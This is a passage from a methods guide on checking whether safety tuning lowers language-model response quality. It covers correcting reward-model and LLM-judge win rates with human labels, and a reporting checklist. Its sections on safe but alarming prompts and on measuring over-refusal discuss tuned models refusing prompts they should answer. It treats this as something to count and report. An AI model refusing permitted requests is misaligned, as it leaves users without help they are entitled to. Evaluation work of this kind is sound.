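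Refusals are a likely source of such splits. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, suggest that some annotators favour strict refusals while others prefer a helpful redirection, but don't measure how many hold each view. They trained ten language models on Anthropic's preference data to tell chosen responses from rejected ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, all ten scored below 0.74. The best result rose to 0.84 when Oprea and Bâra also supplied each response's length, toxicity, similarity to the prompt and whether it looked like a refusal. The reported gain combines all four, so it doesn't show how much the refusal signal contributed.

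People also agree less when two models are close in quality. In Meta's evaluation, three people judged each comparison, and their chance-corrected agreement ranged from 0.37 to 0.55. It was lowest for pairs of models with similar win rates, which a safety-tuned model and its reference often have.

### Which human judgement a claim requires

User satisfaction, factual correctness and compliance with a safety policy are separate criteria, and an answer can do well on one and badly on another. Suppose someone asks for interesting experiments with household chemicals, one of the questions in the study by Zheng and colleagues. A lively answer with clear steps may please the user, but a chemist might notice that one experiment gives off a toxic gas. A reviewer applying a safety policy would ask whether it allows such instructions, even if every step is correct.

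Each claim about a tuned model needs the judgement that bears on it:

| Claim about the tuned model | Judgement required | Suitable judges |
|---|---|---|
| Users like its answers as much as before | Preference or satisfaction | People who want an answer to the question |
| Its answers are as accurate as before | Correctness | Subject experts, or a reliable answer key |
| It declines what it should and answers the rest | Compliance with a written policy | Reviewers trained on that policy |
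| It declines in a more helpful way | Policy compliance first, then preference among the responses that comply | Policy reviewers, then users |

The claim that safety tuning has not reduced response quality usually means that responses to ordinary prompts are still as satisfying and as correct as before. General preference labels measure satisfaction, but they reflect correctness only where the judges can recognise a mistake. A reward model trained on these labels has the same limit. In the 2023 LLaMA study, two of its authors compared the responses themselves. Their judgments are informed opinions on quality, but they don't measure what users would prefer.

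For safe but alarming prompts, evaluators have to decide what the policy requires before they consider user ratings. If the model should answer, even a polite refusal is a mistake, and ratings can show how much it annoys users. If the model should withhold some details, a user's preference for full compliance shouldn't count in the reference model's favour, because full compliance is then a mistake. Users can still help to choose between a direct refusal and a partial answer when both meet the policy.

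Meta's annotators chose whichever response was "helpful while also being safe and honest". If a tuned model lost on this combined question, the result alone would not show whether its answers had become less useful, less safe or less accurate. OpenAI's safe-completion study avoided this problem by asking reviewers about safety and helpfulness separately.

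## Checking and correcting the score with human labels

Once an evaluator has decided which kind of human judgement a claim requires, a few hundred labels of that kind can show how much a reward model's win rate differs from the human win rate, and can be used to correct it. The correction usually doesn't reduce the number of human labels needed by much, because reward models don't agree with people closely enough, but it can prevent a biased score from reversing the result.

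### Collecting the labels

The evaluator draws a random sample from each prompt set before looking at any scores. Each set needs its own sample because a reward model that scores ordinary answers accurately may misscore refusals. Labels and scores must cover the same pairs of responses. For ordinary prompts in the LLaMA study, Bianchi and colleagues compared responses by hand on 50 AlpacaEval prompts but reported the reward model's win rate on 50 other instructions. Readers therefore can't tell from the published results how often the reward model's scores matched the annotators' judgments of quality.

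Their labelling procedure is otherwise a good example to follow. Labellers see shuffled responses without model names, and can choose "both good" or "both poor". Either kind of tie counts as 0.5 in the win rate, but the evaluator should report the two kinds separately, because a tie between two poor responses does not show that response quality was preserved.

At least two people should label each pair independently, so that readers can see how reliable the labels are. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), two annotators settled 80 of 360 labels by discussion. The researchers then repeated the analysis using only the labels on which both had initially agreed, and every main conclusion held. This check is useful, but it should remain secondary in a safety-tuning study because dropping disputed pairs leaves the easy ones.

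### Agreement and balanced errors

Suppose people label 200 ordinary prompts and, to keep the arithmetic simple, name a winner every time. They prefer the tuned model's response on 94 prompts, a win rate of 47%. The reward model prefers it on 110, or 55%, and disagrees with people on 60 prompts. Those totals determine the whole table:

| | Reward model prefers tuned | Reward model prefers reference | Total |
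|---|---|---|---|
| People prefer tuned | 72 | 22 | 94 |
| People prefer reference | 38 | 68 | 106 |
| Total | 110 | 90 | 200 |

The 70% agreement is realistic. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 matched 68.34% of human preferences between chat models' responses.

Disagreements change the win rate only if more of them favour one model than the other. Here 38 errors favour the tuned model and 22 favour the reference model, so the reward model's win rate is (38 − 22) / 200 = 8 points too high. If the 60 errors had split evenly, agreement would still have been 70%, but the reward model's win rate would have matched the human win rate of 47%. If all 60 had favoured the tuned model, it would have been 77%. Agreement of 70% therefore shows only that the bias is at most 30 points in either direction.

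The 95% interval for the estimated bias runs from about 0.5 to 15.5 points, so 200 labels are barely enough to detect a bias that makes a small loss look like a clear win.

If a reward model is equally accurate whichever response is better, its errors cancel out only when the true win rate is 50%. At 70% accuracy, it turns a true win rate of 40% into a measured 46%. An evaluator who had set 45% as the lowest acceptable win rate would then pass the tuned model, given enough prompts. Random error therefore makes it easier to claim that safety tuning did no damage.

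Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the general rule. Write q₁ for the scorer's accuracy on prompts where people prefer the tuned model, and q₀ for its accuracy on the rest. The raw win rate is too high whenever the true rate is below

(1 − q₀) / (2 − q₀ − q₁),

and too low whenever the true rate is above it. In the table, q₁ is 72/94 = 77% and q₀ is 68/106 = 64%, which puts the crossover at about 60%. This reward model would flatter any tuned model with a true win rate below that, as long as its accuracies stayed the same.

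Ties in the human labels need separate treatment because a reward model almost always scores one response higher. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), which proposes a reporting standard for LLM judges, recommends reporting accuracy both with ties and without them. For a reward model, it also helps to report which response it preferred when people saw a tie. If it preferred the tuned model's response in 70% of those pairs, accuracy calculated without ties would not show this bias.

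The labels can also test whether the reward model has learned more than a simple rule. In *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost* (2025), LLM judges with fewer than 7 billion parameters agreed with people no more often than a rule that always chose the longer answer. Computing how often that rule agrees with the labels on the same 200 pairs takes minutes. If the reward model agrees no more often than the rule, its scores provide little evidence about quality.

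Human labels can also help evaluators decide whether to adjust scores for length. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested a length correction on SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries with human quality scores. Like the judge, people scored longer summaries higher, and the correction made the judge worse at finding the best ones. The correction helped on LLMBar, another test set, where people did not share the judge's preference for longer responses.

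Finally, the evaluator should read the pairs in the two error cells and sort them by whether either response is a refusal and which response is longer. Suppose 30 errors favour each model, but most of those favouring the tuned model involve refusals. The errors would then no longer balance on any prompt set with more refusals, or for a version of the model that refuses more often.

### Deriving the correction

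Prediction-powered inference combines a small set of human labels with automatic scores on many more prompts. Write H for the human win rate on n labelled prompts, R_L for the reward model's win rate on the same prompts, and R_U for its win rate on N further prompts that nobody has labelled. Then

corrected win rate = H + w × (R_U − R_L),

where w is a weight.

The expression in brackets compares the reward model's results on the two groups of prompts and uses no human labels. If both groups are random draws from the same set, R_U and R_L are equal on average, so the correction adds no bias as long as its weight is fixed in advance, however poor the reward model is. The correction offsets chance differences between the groups. If the labelled prompts happen to favour the reference model, R_L will probably be lower than R_U, and the formula raises H.

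*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method with a weight of 1. The formula can then be written as R_U − (R_L − H), the reward model's win rate minus its measured bias. For averages such as a win rate, this is the difference estimator long used in survey sampling. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) added the adjustable weight because inaccurate predictions could make the result less precise than an estimate from the human labels alone.

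To find the best weight, write σ_H² for the variance of the human labels, σ_R² for the variance of the reward model's choices, and c for the covariance between the two. The variance of the corrected win rate is

σ_H²/n − 2wc/n + w²σ_R² × (1/n + 1/N).

The first term is the variance from human labels alone. The second is the benefit of using the reward model, which grows with its agreement with people, and the third is the noise it adds. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives

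best w = c / [σ_R² × (1 + n/N)].

When the reward model's choices are unrelated to the labels, c and the weight are both zero, and the estimate equals the human win rate. The formula works unchanged when ties are labeled 0.5. The evaluator can also replace each of the reward model's wins and losses with the Bradley–Terry probability for that pair, so near-ties in score count for less.

### The worked case

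Suppose the reward model also scores responses to 2,000 further prompts, and the tuned model wins 56% of them. Both people and the reward model preferred the tuned response on 72 of the 200 labelled prompts, or 36%, so the covariance is 0.36 − 0.47 × 0.55 = 0.1015. The variance of the reward model's choices is 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475. The best weight is therefore

0.1015 / (0.2475 × 1.1) ≈ 0.37,

and the corrected win rate is 47% + 0.37 × (56% − 55%) = 47.4%.

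| Method | Win rate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone, 2,000 prompts | 56% | 1.1 points | 54–58% |
| Human labels alone, 200 prompts | 47% | 3.5 points | 40–54% |
| Correction with weight 1 | 48% | 4.0 points | 40–56% |
| Correction with weight 0.37 | 47.4% | 3.25 points | 41–54% |

On its own, the reward model seems to show that safety tuning improved the answers, and its interval excludes 50% by a wide margin. The other three methods give no evidence of an improvement and can't rule out a substantial loss. The reward model's interval is narrow because it accounts only for the choice of prompts and not for the model's errors.

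A weight of 1 makes the estimate less precise than human labels alone, because the gap between a label and the reward model's choice has a variance of 0.294, while the labels have a variance of 0.249. When the win rate is near 50%, a weight of 1 helps only if the reward model's choice differs from the label less than about 25% of the time, even with unlimited further prompts.

With the best weight, the standard error falls from 3.5 to 3.25 points. Reaching 3.25 with human labels alone would take about 236 labeled prompts, so scoring 2,000 extra prompts replaces about 36 additional labels. At roughly a dollar per label, that saves less than $50.

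Estimating the weight from the labels adds a little extra error, which becomes negligible in large samples. *A Note on the Prediction-Powered Bootstrap* (2024) describes a simple way to compute confidence intervals by resampling both groups of prompts, and the method allows for an estimated weight.

### How much labelling a reward model can save

The saving depends on how closely the reward model's choices follow the labels. With a win rate near 50%, balanced errors and unlimited further prompts, n labels become worth n / [1 − (2A − 1)²] labels, where A is the rate of agreement:

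| Agreement with human labels | What 200 labels become worth |
|---|---|
| 62% | 212 |
| 70% | 238 |
| 80% | 313 |
| 85% | 392 |
| 90% | 556 |

The agreement rate in the first row is close to the rate at which the better reward models trained by Malik and colleagues matched single votes from Chatbot Arena. Doubling the value of the labels takes about 85% agreement. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that no correction can more than double that value when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. In the paper's experiments, the savings in labels were even smaller.

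On real preference data, correcting the bias matters more than saving labels. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) used human votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other chat models, with 414 to 494 votes per pair. They used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges, treated a random 10% of the votes as labelled, and repeated the split 1,000 times. In three of the six combinations of judge and model pair, 90% confidence intervals based on the judge's raw verdicts never contained the true win rate. With the best-weight correction, the intervals contained it close to 90% of the time in all six.

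Those corrected intervals were 27 to 30 points wide on average. The 41 to 49 human votes alone would have given intervals at most about 26 points wide, so adding the judges' verdicts on the other 90% of comparisons did not narrow the intervals here.

Lee and colleagues recommend a different correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which comes from the evaluation of medical tests. It solves for the true win rate using the two accuracies:

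corrected win rate = (R_U + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

In the worked case this gives 49.5%, with a standard error of 8.3 points. The standard error is large because the method divides by only 0.41, which magnifies every error in the estimated accuracies. If a scorer is equally accurate in both directions, this method beats human labels alone only when that accuracy is at least about 85%. Lee and colleagues tested seven LLM judges on Chatbot Arena and found none accurate enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was on the easier AlpacaEval comparisons.

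The estimator's one advantage is that it remains unbiased when the tuned model wins more often in the labelled sample than elsewhere, provided both accuracies stay the same. This makes it attractive for reusing old labels, but a reward model's accuracy can change greatly with the share of refusals. Drawing the labelled prompts at random avoids this problem.

### Labels for each tuned version

Studies often test several versions of a model, and reusing one version's labels to correct the others can make the results worse. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows this with two chat models answering biology questions that have known answers. Gemma 3 12B's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's. The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Its J (q₀ + q₁ − 1, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect marking) was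 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen.

| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma over Qwen | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw marks | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, labels shared between models | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Best-weight correction, separate labels | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Sharing the labels more than doubled the error in the estimated gap. Using separate labels put the correct model ahead again but overstated its lead, and the interval still excluded the true value. Fiedler therefore recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them, and making a weaker claim when J is low rather than choosing the method that gives the most favourable estimate.

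A heavily safety-tuned version may refuse more often and in different words than a lightly tuned one, so a reward model's accuracy may well differ between them. Labelling six versions separately, on 200 prompts from each of three sets, takes 3,600 labels. A plan that needs fewer labels is to narrow down the versions using raw scores, then label only the final version's responses to new prompts.

In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) fit a correction to the score using a small sample of expensive, trusted labels, then use a few such labels from each system to test whether the correction still holds. On 4,961 prompts and five systems, with trusted labels for 5% of the data, the method ordered 99% of system pairs correctly at a fourteenth of the cost. One system, built to be adversarial, failed the test, in which case the method gives no estimate of its score. Ordering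 systems is easier than measuring a loss of a few points, so a final claim about response quality still needs its own labels.

### Using several reward models

A study that uses several reward models chosen in advance should report each one's raw win rate, each one's table of agreements and errors for every prompt set, and the share of prompts on which all the reward models chose the same response.

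The corrected win rates will agree with each other much more closely than the raw ones do, but this is only weak evidence that they are accurate. Each is the same human win rate with a small adjustment, so if the labelled prompts happen to be unrepresentative, the error affects them all.

The evaluator can also combine the reward models before making the correction. The simplest way is to replace the single model's choice with the share of reward models that prefer the tuned response (0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1 for three models). If three models were each right 70% of the time and made independent errors, their majority vote would be right 78% of the time. Real reward models share errors, so the gain will be smaller, but the evaluator can measure it with the labels. If the evaluator uses labels to set each reward model's weight, the same labels can't also be used to measure the combined score's errors.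 One solution is to set the weights with half the labels, correct the score with the other half, and then swap the halves.

An evaluator may want to label extra prompts on which the reward models disagree, because these are often the most informative. The final calculation then has to weight each group by its share of the original prompts. Suppose the reward models disagree on 600 of 2,000 prompts, and people label 100 prompts from each group. If the tuned model wins 35% of the disputed prompts and 53% of the others, its win rate is 0.3 × 35% + 0.7 × 53% = 47.6%. A simple average of the 200 labels would give 44%.

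This works when the evaluator fixes the sampling plan before anyone sees a label. An evaluator who uses earlier labels to choose the next prompt needs other methods. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work on correcting LLM judges assumes that earlier preferences don't influence which comparisons people label, and it develops a ranking method that drops this assumption.

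### When another tool is better

Evaluators can give an LLM judge the developer's safety policy as a rubric, a written list of what counts as a good response, whereas a reward model reflects that policy only if its training labels did. The LLM judge is therefore better for deciding, for example, whether a partially compliant response withheld the right details.

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested rubrics on RewardBench's safety pairs, using three small Qwen 3 models as judges. The rubrics described a correct refusal and penalised refusals of safe prompts. The table gives each judge's accuracy.

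| Judge | Plain prompt | With reasoning | With rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 47.8% | 48.1% | 44.0% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 71.6% | 71.7% | 84.5% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 84.2% | 87.7% | 95.3% |

For the two larger models, a rubric helped much more than letting the judge reason before its verdict, and it increased compute by only about a quarter. The smallest model was no better than guessing under any condition.

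These gains may be inflated. The researchers wrote a separate rubric for each part of RewardBench, which already separates prompts that deserve a refusal from prompts that deserve an answer, so each rubric could reveal much of the correct verdict. An evaluator should therefore use one rubric for all the prompts and check it against human labels. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, giving a stronger judge the policy document made it stricter but no better at telling good work from bad, and had no effect on a weaker judge.

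LLM judges can also favour a response because of its position. When Jayarao and colleagues swapped the two responses in each safety pair, the 4B model with a plain prompt gave the same verdict on 89% of pairs. Evaluators need to judge each pair in both orders and count a changed verdict as a tie. A reward model avoids this problem because it scores each response separately.

An evaluator can measure over-refusal without a preference score by giving both models the same safe prompts that sound alarming and counting full refusals, partial refusals and answers. If the reference model refuses 5 of 250 prompts and the tuned model refuses 30, over-refusal has risen from 2% to 12%.

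Reading 500 responses is feasible and more reliable than searching for stock phrases. On the physical-safety prompts, Bianchi and colleagues counted responses that began with "No" or "I am sorry". One of the safe replies in their own training data begins "As an AI language model", so their count would miss a refusal from a tuned model that copied that reply. A trained refusal classifier also makes mistakes, but its refusal rate can be corrected with hand labels on a random sample, using the same formula used to correct a win rate.

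### A checklist for authors and reviewers

Authors should report:

1. The claim, the human judgement it requires, and the smallest loss that would count against it, all fixed before scoring.
2. The exact version of every reward model and LLM judge, when and why they chose it, and any training data it shares with the tuned model.
3. A separate win rate for each prompt set, with the number of prompts, the treatment of ties, and both models' refusal counts.
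4. How they drew the labelled prompts, who labelled them, what question and options those people saw, and how often they agreed with one another.
5. The two-by-two table of human and reward-model choices for each prompt set, with ties listed separately. Readers can recalculate agreement, bias and the best weight from it.
6. The raw, human-only and corrected win rates side by side, with the weight and an interval that includes the uncertainty from labelling.
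7. The result from every reward model chosen in advance, including the unfavourable ones.
8. The agreement achieved by always choosing the longer response.
9. The responses, scores and labels themselves, where they are safe to release.

A reviewer can use the following questions to find the most serious problems quickly:

| If the paper reports | Ask |
|---|---|
| Only a reward-model win rate | Which model did the scoring errors favour, and how do the authors know? |
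| High agreement with people | How did the errors split between the two models, and did the labels include refusals? |
| A rate close to 50% as proof of no loss | Does the interval exclude the loss the authors would consider unacceptable, after correction for scoring errors? |
| A corrected rate | Did the labels come from this tuned version and this prompt set? |
| One rate for all prompts | What happens on ordinary prompts alone? |
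| A gain from the best of several versions | Did the authors test that version again on new prompts? |
| No test of safe but alarming prompts | How often does each model refuse them? |
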